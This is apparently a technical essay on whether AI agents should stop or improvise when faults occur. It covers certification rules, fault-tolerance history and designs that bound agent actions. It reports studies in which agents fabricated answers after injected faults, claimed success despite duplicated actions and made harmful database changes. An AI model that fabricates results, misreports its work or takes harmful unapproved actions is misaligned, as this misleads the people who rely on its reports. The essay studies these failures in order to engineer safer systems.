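Specialists disagree about whether such systems are deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group on aviation AI, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of a trained network are neither random nor unpredictable. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the European working group and its American partner, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. Separating three properties that people call adaptive or non-deterministic resolves much of this disagreement.

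If a system continues to learn after approval, its behaviour can change and make the test results out of date. An agent with fixed weights can also learn if it keeps notes, although discussions of this problem usually concern changes to a model's weights. Suppose the invoice agent writes "use net_amount for this supplier" in a file that it reads every night. That note changes its later choices, even though nobody has retrained the model.

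A system may also give different outputs for the same input, so engineers have to run each test repeatedly to estimate how often the system passes. If they control the server, they can remove this variation by making sampling and arithmetic deterministic.

A system may be free to choose its own actions. Engineers can't list everything it might do, so they can't write a requirement or a test for each possibility. This is true even if the weights are fixed and every calculation is repeatable.

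A component can have any of these properties without the others:

| Component | Learns after approval | Varies on the same input | Chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old invoice import | No | No | No |
| Retry after a random pause | No | Yes | No |
| Cruising-altitude network | No | No | No |
| Spam filter that retrains itself every night | Yes | No | No |
| Invoice agent on a hosted model | No | Yes | Yes |
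| Invoice agent on a deterministic server | No | No | Yes |
| Invoice agent that keeps notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Collins Aerospace network has the same three entries as the old import job, so its approval is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a component that chooses its own actions. The network was a new problem for the FAA because nobody could trace its behaviour to requirements, a further difficulty that the invoice agent shares.

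### Rules about change after approval

Most rules for adaptive systems deal with learning after approval. EASA's 2024 guidance applies only to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and calls for different methods of assurance for each. Initial approvals will be for fixed models because a learning system may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and weaken its original safety, the agency warns in a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

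EASA's conditions also cover the hardware and software platform that runs the model. If either changes, the developers have to analyse the impact and identify which evidence they need to renew. This is sensible even for a frozen model, since new hardware can round its calculations differently.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical-device makers get planned changes authorised in advance. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

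This could help a manufacturer replace one version of a language model with the next, if the plan specified the tests that the new version had to pass. But the modifications must be specific enough to verify, and a manufacturer that rents its model may not know what the provider will release next year or when it will withdraw the current version.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, contains a similar idea. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment before they sell them, and another after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

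None of these rules is designed for an improvised recovery. When the invoice agent finds the supplier's new address or chooses a new field, it uses the same weights, instructions and tools as the night before. Nobody has modified the system, so there is no modification to assess. Its behaviour may still be entirely new, because the approved system could already act in many different ways.

### An older warning about automatic recovery

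IEC 61508, an industrial standard for electronic safety systems such as the shutdown equipment in a chemical plant, addresses recovery directly. Its third part covers software. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

The 2010 edition includes a table of techniques for software architecture, with a recommendation for each level. Two entries are relevant to agents. "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" covers using AI to respond to faults, and "dynamic reconfiguration" covers moving a system's functions onto the equipment that still works after a failure. The table makes no recommendation about either technique at SIL 1 and lists both as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

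"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since developers may use the technique if they justify it during safety planning and agree on it with their assessor. The entry on artificial intelligence also predates language models by many years, so it can't have been written with today's agents in mind. Still, the description fits an agent that devises its own response to a fault much better than it fits the cruising-altitude network, which only advises a pilot.

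The entry on dynamic reconfiguration is a reminder that determinism isn't the only concern. A program that moves its functions according to fixed rules can be deterministic, but each combination of failed parts may leave the system in a different arrangement, and someone has to show that all of those arrangements are safe. By contrast, the table highly recommends graceful degradation at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Developers using that technique decide beforehand which functions the system will give up first when resources run short. Both techniques are forms of recovery, but graceful degradation gives an assessor a short, planned sequence to examine.

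### Where language-model agents stand in late 2026

Aviation rules are moving towards systems with more autonomy, but the documents closest to adoption remain narrow. According to the working group's 2025 slides, the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324, the joint American and European standard for machine learning, covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It bars models from adapting after approval and limits the software to level C or below. At the time, the committee planned to publish in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE was targeting December 31. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

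On November 10, 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. EASA will address generative AI, which includes language models, later.

The broadest text is Proposed Issue 03, a draft of EASA's next guidance. EASA (2026) released it in June and accepted comments until August 12. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules, and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. The invoice agent, which works unsupervised, would fall into this last group.

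According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, the draft also takes a cautious step towards allowing ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. This is not approval of agents, and the guidance isn't binding. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

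| Document | Status in late 2026 | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted by the FAA and EASA | No method for learned behaviour |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, with approvals case by case | No specific method; fixed models first |
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding | Left for later |
| EASA guidance, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, consultation closed | Some scope for language models, under strict limits |
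| EASA specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Generative AI to follow |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Outside the first edition |
| IEC 61508-3 | Edition of 2010 | AI fault correction not recommended from SIL 2 |
| FDA change plans | Final guidance | Planned changes to AI devices; no rules specific to agents |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phased in | Duties depend on use; no separate regime for agents |

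EASA's 2024 guidance limits criticality as well as technology. It excludes levels A and B, the two most critical, because developers have little experience with the new methods and some of the means for meeting the hardest objectives don't exist yet. The time needed for testing is another reason for caution. If 100 aircraft each flew ten hours a day with a new component, the fleet would need about 300 days without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours. To rule out a rate of one in a billion hours, it would need about 8,200 years.

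Widening the technical scope of EASA's guidance would not be enough to allow improvised recovery. EASA expects developers to monitor for inputs that leave the operational design domain. When the supplier renames the "amount" field, the invoice agent's input leaves any domain that its developers could reasonably have declared. A monitor built to the guidance would flag the supplier's response, and the system would switch to whatever degraded mode the developers had planned, just when the agent's ability to improvise becomes useful.

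The developers could declare a wider domain that includes unforeseen formats, but they would then have to show that their data represent such formats. They might collect hundreds of past format changes and measure how well the agent handles them, but the next change might be unlike any of those.

### Bounded behaviour in place of determinism

Certification does not strictly require determinism. Under the AI Act, providers must keep high-risk systems consistently accurate and robust to an appropriate level, which does not require identical answers. The slides on ARP6983/ED-324 describe a performance-based approach with thresholds for acceptable error. According to mefby, EASA's draft recognises that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds.

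Regulators license pilots after a limited number of tests, even though pilots' behaviour varies too. The comparison with adaptive agents has some force, since a flight examiner doesn't demand the same control movements on every approach. But examiners can draw on long experience of how people with similar training behave outside the test, and there is no comparable record for a newly released model. In its roadmap, the FAA also advises against treating AI as a person, and it wants responsibility to stay with the people who design the system.

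In a more practical version of the argument, engineers first establish what the component can't do, whatever its output, and then estimate how often it makes mistakes within those limits. In the invoice import, the ledger tool could reject any entry whose invoice number is already in the ledger. The tool is ordinary code, so its developers can trace each line to a requirement, measure test coverage and freeze the version. The rule against duplicates then holds whatever the agent proposes. Runtime assurance applies this idea to safety-critical systems by having a verified component monitor an unverified one.

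The split appears to save a lot of testing. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1 of 100 runs, and a check misses 1 of 1,000 mistakes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an undetected mistake occurs in 1 of 100,000 runs. An engineer testing the whole system would need 299,572 clean runs to rule out a higher rate. Testing the two parts separately would take 299 trials for the agent and 2,995 for the check, or 3,294 in total.

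The assumption of independence is the weak point, and Butler and Finelli criticise it in systems where several teams write versions of the same program and the computer compares their outputs. Experiments gave reason to doubt that the versions fail independently, and no feasible test could confirm independence at the low failure rates that aircraft require.

An agent and its check can also fail on the same input. If a supplier sends a credit note, which records a refund, the agent might enter the amount as money owed to the supplier. A check that looks for the same figure in the supplier's response would find it and approve the entry. Such a check could catch 999 of 1,000 invented figures and still miss every credit note entered this way.

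The engineer could measure how often the check misses the agent's real mistakes, but she would need 2,995 of those mistakes. An agent that errs in 1 of 100 runs takes about 299,500 runs to make that many, which is almost exactly the number of runs she was trying to avoid. Artificial mistakes are easier to produce, but she would have to guess which mistakes the agent is likely to make.

A tester can check the rule against duplicates without counting failures over repeated trials. She can read the few lines of code that compare invoice numbers and confirm that they reject any number already in the ledger, whatever led the agent to submit it. The evidence comes from the structure of the code, as it does under DO-178C. No comparable rule determines whether an unfamiliar field holds the amount the ledger needs, so she has to rely on trials for that decision, and the failure rate she measures applies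 only to suppliers like the ones she tested.

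## When stopping is safer than recovering

The engineer can't test the invoice agent on every format a supplier might introduce, so she has to decide in advance what it should do when it encounters a new one. It could stop and alert her, as the old import did, or try to work around the problem itself, as GitHub Next recommends. Engineers were debating this choice decades before agents built on language models existed.

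### Halting before the damage spreads

A faulty computer can fail to deliver its result, or it can pass wrong data to other machines that act on it. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building systems from processors that prevent the second kind of harm by halting on any internal failure before its effects become visible outside.

Halting is not enough if the work still has to get done. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, also requires that other processors can detect the halt and that part of the halted processor's storage survives for them to read. One of them can then take over from the last good state.

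Schneider acknowledges that real processors don't behave like this and shows how to approximate one that does. Several processors run the same program, and the storage system compares what they try to write. If the requests differ, it rejects the write and halts the whole group. With $k+1$ copies this works for up to $k$ failures. If all the copies fail in the same way, their requests match and the storage system doesn't detect the failure.

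The programming language Erlang applies a similar idea to software errors, under the slogan "let it crash". Armstrong, its co-creator, explained the reasoning in his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003). An Erlang program consists of many processes that share no data, so an error in one doesn't corrupt the others. Armstrong repeats the central rule in his slides for *Erlang A Language For Programming Reliable Systems*: a process should do its job or fail as soon as possible. Another process can then detect the failure and the reason for it, and decide what to do next.

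Both designs leave recovery to a component that is still healthy. In an improvising agent, however, the same model that ran into the fault also diagnoses it, repairs it and reports on the repair.

Both designs also depend on detecting the fault. An agent told to stop at the first fault will not stop if it takes "net_amount" as the obvious replacement for the expected field. Stopping reliably therefore requires ordinary code that checks for that field.

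Armstrong's thesis also advises that a system try something simpler when it can't do what it should. *Joe Armstrong's Thesis* (2009), a blog post by a developer whose system places financial orders, objects that some tasks have no simpler version. That system can't place an order that it can't fully validate. Similarly, the invoice import has no simpler task to fall back on, because it has to record the right sum for what the company owes.

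### Backup plans that nobody has run

Around 2001, Amazon's website started to show shipping speeds for every product. The database that held them couldn't keep up with the traffic, so each web server kept a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

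Jacob Gabrielson tells this story in Amazon's article on fallbacks, which is based on an internal document he wrote in 2006. He argues that fallback code is hard to test because it runs only when other things are already broken. Simulating one failed cache would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only with failures on many machines. Bugs can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. A fallback also usually has some disadvantage, or the company would use it all the time.

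Amazon therefore prefers to make the normal path more reliable, or to return an error and let the calling program retry. If a service needs a second path, Amazon's engineers run it continuously alongside the first, so it gets as much use as the first.

An improvised recovery has never been run before the agent needs it. Agents do avoid the bugs that hide in rarely used recovery code, because the same loop handles both normal operation and failures. But a recovery can do harm even when the code works as intended. Amazon's fallback code did what its programmers meant it to do, and it caused an outage because every server sent a direct query at once. An agent that bypasses a failed cache could do the same.

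The best-known figures on faulty responses to errors come from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of 198 randomly selected failures in five widely used distributed systems, including the database Cassandra and the Hadoop file system. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other failures involved faulty error handling.

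| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut everything down for too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The developers had left the handler unfinished | 2% |
| The handler had another mistake that simple tests would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex bug | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

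Yuan and colleagues started from reported failures and, as they acknowledge, did not count the errors that programs handled correctly, so the 92% does not measure how often error handling fails. The figure also covers few quiet failures. Wrong results were the main symptom in 44 of the 198 failures but in only one of the catastrophic ones, because a wrong answer rarely keeps everyone from using the system.

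The study also doesn't show that stopping is always better. In one case, a brief glitch in Hadoop's central server made every storage server shut itself down unnecessarily. In another, the database HBase failed to split a table, logged the error and carried on, which lost the data. The developers fixed both problems by adding a retry.

The study is better evidence against untested responses. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Engineers can write such tests because the handler exists before the fault occurs, whereas an improvised recovery does not.

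### Servers that kept working

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a C compiler that takes the opposite approach to failing fast. Programs built with it detect attempts to read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Instead of stopping, as a safe program normally would, they discard the invalid write or make up a value for the invalid read, and continue.

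The made-up values run through the small whole numbers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. The variety matters because a program searching memory for a particular value will loop forever if it never finds it.

This worked on every server program they tested, though it sounds reckless. The mail program Pine, for example, set aside too little memory for senders' names with many special characters. The ordinary version crashed on such a message, and a version with safety checks stopped with an error. Either way, one bad message kept the user from opening any mail. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short in the message list, where long names didn't fit anyway, and displayed it correctly when the user opened the message.

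In the mail program Mutt, the same treatment shortened the name of a mail folder. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, so the technique had turned a fault nobody had planned for into an error that Mutt already had code to handle.

Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short error propagation distances: an error in one request has little effect on later ones. They expect the technique to suit numerical programs less well, because a single wrong value can spread through the whole calculation. They also consider it less useful where people can conveniently stop the program and wait for help. Both limits apply to the invoice import. A wrong sum in the ledger spreads to payments, tax returns and annual accounts, and the import can stop until an engineer is available in the morning.

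Stopping sometimes kept the service running too. The web server Apache does roughly what Armstrong recommends, handling requests in a pool of separate processes and replacing any that die. Rinard and colleagues report that, as a result, the version that stopped at each memory error kept serving other users.

### What a successful repair hides

Suppose an API setting is renamed, and every night for a year the agent gets past the error by reading the new name in the error message. Nobody updates the tool because nobody knows it is out of date. Then the supplier shortens its error messages, the agent can no longer find the name, and the import fails. The engineer now has to track down a change that the old import would have exposed a year earlier by failing.

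Rinard and colleagues concede that their technique has this drawback, because anything that makes a program more resilient to errors reduces the harm those errors do, and so reduces the incentive to find and remove them. They also warn of a bystander effect, in which developers take less care because they expect the recovery mechanism to catch their mistakes. They suggest banning the technique during development as one remedy.

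Their compiler can write a log, which preserves some of the lost information but helps only if somebody reads it. Amazon goes further by measuring how often retries happen and alerting a team when the rate rises. An agent's recoveries are harder to count because they can look like ordinary work. A second request with a different setting might be a repair or the next step in a search.

### A shutdown that destroyed a rocket

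On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. Two identical units measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came from Ariane 4 and included a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in this routine grew too large to convert to a 16-bit integer. The failed conversion raised an exception. The specification required each unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving diagnostic data and shutting down its processor.

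The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". Shutting down on an error made sense for random hardware faults, which rarely strike both units at once. But a software error affects every copy that receives the same input, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. Armstrong wrote in a 2003 email that replication protects against hardware errors but not software errors.

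The shutdown also did not meet the requirements of Schneider's design, because the effects of the failure reached the main computer and no other unit could take over. If the software had discarded the oversized number, as Rinard's compiler discards an invalid write, the rocket would probably have flown on, because the number no longer served a purpose.

The accident is a strong argument against stopping automatically on every error, but it does little to support improvisation, because the Board's remedies were all things that engineers could specify and test beforehand. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, testing with realistic flight data, and never letting a sensor stop sending the best data it has. The developers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four because they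 believed that the other three, including the one that failed, could not grow too large.

### A model of the choice

A small calculation can compare the two policies. Let $S$ be the cost of stopping. If the agent tries to recover, it succeeds with probability $a$ and costs nothing. With probability $u$ it goes wrong unnoticed, at cost $L$. Otherwise it gives up and reports the fault, which costs $S$ as before. The expected cost of letting it try is

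$$uL + (1-a-u)S$$

This is less than $S$ when

$$\frac{L}{S} < 1 + \frac{a}{u}$$

The right-hand side is a break-even ratio. If it is 5, the agent should try to recover only if an unnoticed error does less than five times as much harm as a stop.

The fault-injection experiments by Kaynar and colleagues supply rough values, with correct answers as $a$ and fabricated ones as $u$:

| Agents and faults | Correct ($a$) | Fabricated ($u$) | Break-even ratio |
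|---|---|---|---|
| All four models, all faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4, all faults | 67.6% | 5.5% | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all faults | 62.9% | 19.0% | 4.3 |
| All four models, database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 10.1 |
| All four models, timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 5.1 |
| All four models, partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 2.0 |
| All four models, permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 1.4 |
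| All four models with a monitor, all faults | 56.3% | 10.8% | 6.2 |

The break-even ratios of DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by a factor of three, which a company would miss if it chose between them by success rate alone.

Permission errors have the lowest ratio even though agents usually reported them honestly. Recovery hardly ever worked, so there was little to gain from trying.

Even the best agent, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated an answer in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Since $a$ can't exceed $1-u$, the break-even ratio here is at most $1/u$, or 3.7, no matter how often the agent was right.

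The ratios are probably somewhat too favourable to recovery. In 118 of the 2,100 runs the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and the percentages include those runs. The averages also depend on the researchers' mix of faults, and a real company will face a different mix.

### The invoice import by numbers

Suppose the engineer's time costs $100 an hour. If the import stops, she needs two hours to ask the supplier about the new fields and change the code, so $S$ is $200, assuming no late-payment penalty. If the agent enters net instead of gross sums, somebody has to correct forty entries. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 13 hours, so $L$ is $1,333 and $L/S$ is 6.7.

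This is above the average agent's break-even ratio of 3.6 and below DeepSeek-V4's 13.3, so whether the agent should stop depends on which rates apply. None of the nine faults was a renamed field in an otherwise successful response. Partial data is the closest, because it also contains real figures in a valid format and no error. Its break-even ratio is 2.0, so by that measure the agent should stop.

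A stronger model might do much better with this change. If it always picks one of the two fields instead of stopping to ask, recovery is the better policy as long as it picks wrongly less than 15% of the time. The engineer could test this by giving the agent a variety of realistic format changes. Nineteen correct choices in a row would be reasonable evidence that its error rate is below 15%.

But the 15% assumes that a mistake lasts only one night. If the agent makes the same choice every night and an accountant notices after $n$ nights, the loss is $nL$, while stopping still costs $S$ once because the engineer repairs the import the next morning. The condition becomes

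$$\frac{L}{S} < \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{a}{u}\right)$$

If an error starts on Tuesday night and goes unnoticed until Friday, $n$ is 3, and the acceptable error rate falls from 15% to 5%. She would then need 59 correct choices in a row. This stricter requirement is one way to measure the harm of losing the diagnosis. Stopping is more disruptive on the first night, but it starts the repair.

### What the averages leave out

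The model assumes that a successful recovery takes no extra work. This is nearly true, since a fault in Kraishan's trials added about half a step to two steps to a run, and the model's other simplifications matter more.

Errors in several copies of an agent may not be independent. Suppose an accounting firm runs the invoice agent for 100 clients who all buy from the same supplier, and each copy has a 17.3% chance of an unnoticed error when the format changes. If the copies err independently, about 17 ledgers will be wrong after each change. If they all make the same choice, usually none will be wrong, but 17.3% of the time all 100 will. The average is the same, so the model gives the same result for both cases. The difference matters to the firm because it has enough staff to correct 17 ledgers in a week but not 100.

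Copies of fixed code are even more alike than copies of an agent. But when the "amount" field disappears, all 100 copies of the old import stop, so the firm has 100 missing imports instead of 100 wrong ledgers. An engineer can then fix all the copies with one repair.

The model also needs the average loss, and rare disasters can dominate an average. Suppose 99 of 100 unnoticed errors cost twice as much as a stop, and the other costs 1,000 times as much, as when an agent deletes a live database. The average is then

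$$0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 \approx 12$$

A company that had seen only the ordinary errors would estimate $L/S$ at 2 and let an average agent recover, but the true value is 12, so the agent should stop. After 50 unnoticed errors, there is still a 61% chance that none has been a disaster, which makes experience an unreliable basis for estimating $L$. If a single loss could bankrupt the company, it should not base the decision on average losses, even if it has estimated them correctly.

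### Conditions that favour each choice

Engineers rarely know $a$, $u$, $S$ and $L$ precisely, but they can often tell which are large. Which ones are large depends mostly on whether the system has a safe state, whether people can undo a mistake, whether anyone would notice it, and how long the work can wait.

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop without causing harm, and having one keeps $S$ low. The invoice agent is in a safe state before it writes anything, because stopping then leaves the ledger unchanged. But a safe state can disappear during a run, as the rocket's did at lift-off. If the agent writes entries one at a time and a fault occurs after the twentieth, stopping leaves only half the night's invoices in the ledger, and restarting the run may enter those twenty again.

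Reversibility limits $L$. An accountant can correct a ledger entry, but recovering a payment to a supplier depends on the supplier's cooperation, and a deleted database may be impossible to restore. Reversibility helps most where mistakes are easy to detect, because people can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed.

The easier a wrong result is to detect, the lower $u$ is. Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors far more often than wrong values, which is a reason to allow more recovery after an error message. However, recovering from an explicit error can produce a wrong result that is hard to detect. If the supplier's server refuses a login, the agent will notice, but if it then imports last month's invoices from a folder, the job ends with plausible sums and no error.

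Time pressure raises $S$, because waiting does more harm the longer it takes somebody to arrive. The nightly import can wait six hours for an engineer, whereas a rocket can't wait one second. Urgency favours recovery, but it also leaves no time for anyone to review what the agent is about to do, so a prepared response is more valuable than an improvised one. In Gabrielson's example, an airport plans in advance for its display boards to fail. Passengers can't wait for the repair, so staff write the gates on whiteboards, even though these are hard to read and sometimes wrong.

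| Situation | If the system stops | If recovery goes wrong | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier renames an invoice field | Some payments may be late | Wrong sums in the ledger, no alert | Stop and ask |
| Supplier's server is briefly unavailable, nothing written yet | Some payments may be late | Almost nothing, since repeating a read changes no data | Retry a fixed number of times |
| Duplicate check is unavailable | Some payments may be late | The company pays an invoice twice | Stop before writing |
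| Pine receives a malformed sender's name | The user can't read any mail | A shortened name in a list | Continue |
| Airport display boards fail | Passengers can't find their gates | Some passengers go to the wrong gate | Use the planned fallback |
| Ariane 5's alignment routine fails in flight | The rocket is lost | Nothing, since the result has no further use | Ignore the error and keep sending flight data |

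The three invoice rows involve the same agent and ledger, and stopping has the same downside in each, but the agent should retry in one case and stop in the other two. A single instruction to be cautious or resourceful can't cover all three. The engineer has to set a policy for each action, and the strictest should apply just before the agent writes to the ledger.

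## Designs that limit what a recovering agent can do

A policy for each action works only if something other than the agent enforces it. An agent instructed in its prompt to stop before writing to the ledger may still write to it. Engineers can instead build limits into the surrounding system. They can set the order of the steps in advance, prevent the agent from applying its own changes, undo harmful changes, hand control to a simpler program, or keep the agent away from the live system.

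### A fixed workflow with saved checkpoints

In durable execution, a program saves the result of each step so that a run can continue after a crash. *Determinism during replay*, part of AWS's documentation for its version, explains that the program starts again from its first line after an interruption, but each completed step returns its saved result without executing. The code between the steps does run again, so it has to be deterministic. If that code generated a new transaction number each time, for example, the payment step might charge the customer twice.

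A call to a language model can be one of the saved steps. Temporal (2025), a company that sells durable-execution software, gives the example of an agent that crashes after booking flights to Whistler in Canada. If the agent started over, it might book flights to Japan, but with the saved record it goes on to look for hotels in Whistler.

This makes a run recoverable but doesn't limit what the agent can do. In Temporal's sample code, the model can choose any available tool at each turn. To limit it, engineers have to write the steps in advance and call the model only where they need its judgement. The invoice import might look like this:

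1. Fetch the invoices and save the response.
2. Look for the "amount" field.
3. If it is missing, ask the model which field replaces it.
4. Look up each invoice number in the ledger.
5. Write the new entries.

The model chooses a field, but it can't skip the lookup or write to the ledger. These limits also rule out most improvised recoveries. If the supplier moves its invoices to a new address, step 1 fails and the import stops. The model can also still choose the wrong field. The saved record keeps that choice the same throughout one night's run, but the model chooses again the next night.

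A program that uses checkpoints can also repeat work. If it crashes after writing to the ledger but before recording that it did so, it may write the same entries again when it resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks for agent workflows and found that no two handled resumption the same way. CrewAI repeated completed work, although its documentation says it doesn't. LangGraph repeated work after a crash but not after a planned pause. When several processes at once resumed a run that had paused for human approval, every one of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations.

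The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service executes it only once. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services that sometimes failed. The leading models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when they could immediately look up whether the failed request had taken effect, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

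Li proves that more careful checking can't prevent duplicates unless the agent knows how late a request can arrive. A lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one takes effect, so an agent that always retries lost requests will sometimes retry a delayed one. When every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent had reported success. For the invoice import, the supplier's name and the invoice number could together serve as the key.

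An idempotency key prevents a second write, but the program can't use it to determine whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a system just after its actions had taken effect. The system created no duplicates, but when it had no way to check the target afterwards, it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 trials. With the full set of safeguards, the system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the unprotected version, which would hardly matter for forty invoices a night.

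### An agent that proposes and a program that applies

Another design lets the agent propose any change but lets only a deterministic program make it. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes such a design for the Postgres database. One model, the Analyst, drafts a change. The deterministic program, the Actor, rehearses it on a copy of the database. A second model, the Auditor, reviews the proposal and the rehearsal results, and can approve the proposal, reject it or send it back. The Actor then applies approved changes.

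When leading models acted alone on live test clusters (groups of database servers), they made 13 harmful changes. The company replayed the models' changes through its design, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the other 378.

PostgresAI tested its own design on changes it had already collected, so the results may not hold for new ones. The 378 changes include some that the company had not classified as safe or harmful. The test included only 13 harmful changes, so the true share of harmful changes that the design would block could plausibly be as low as 64%.

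A rehearsal can also miss differences between the copy and the live system. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because the main server didn't seem to use them. Another server, which answered read requests, did use them, and its performance collapsed. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3 approved a change that would lock a table, because the change had run quickly on a small table. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake and blocked almost everything.

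*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) also restricts what the agent can propose. Its system repairs cloud services with seven actions, such as restarting a service, diverting its traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. Each action has a declared way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checks every plan and returns a specific reason for any rejection. By default, it blocks anything irreversible, including payments.

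In simulation, agents with unrestricted tools did harm in 77% of incidents. Limiting them to the seven actions reduced this to 24%, and adding a reviewing agent reduced it to 4%. On running test services, unrestricted agents did harm in 27 of 30 incidents, while the limited agents did harm in none of 80. The agents added about 13 seconds of model time, so services that normally restarted in 10 seconds took 23. Bindschaedler concludes that the design makes recovery safer but not faster.

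### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Instead of judging a repair beforehand, a system can try it and reverse it if it does harm. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair cloud systems in this way. They measure how bad a state $s$ is by

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each counts, and a complete crash counts as infinitely bad. The system keeps a repair only if

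$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}})$$

If a repair leaves the problem more severe than before, the system restores the earlier state. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, installing a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the change. If every undo is exact, no sequence of completed repairs can leave the system worse than when the agents started. Customers may still suffer while a repair is under way.

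The agents can choose any repair of up to 20 commands, as long as each command has an undo. The system rejects destructive commands or makes them reversible, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Only one agent may make changes at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested how much undo contributes, using GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
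|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |

Retries helped little unless the system first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The test was small, and a newer model than GPT-4o might need fewer attempts.

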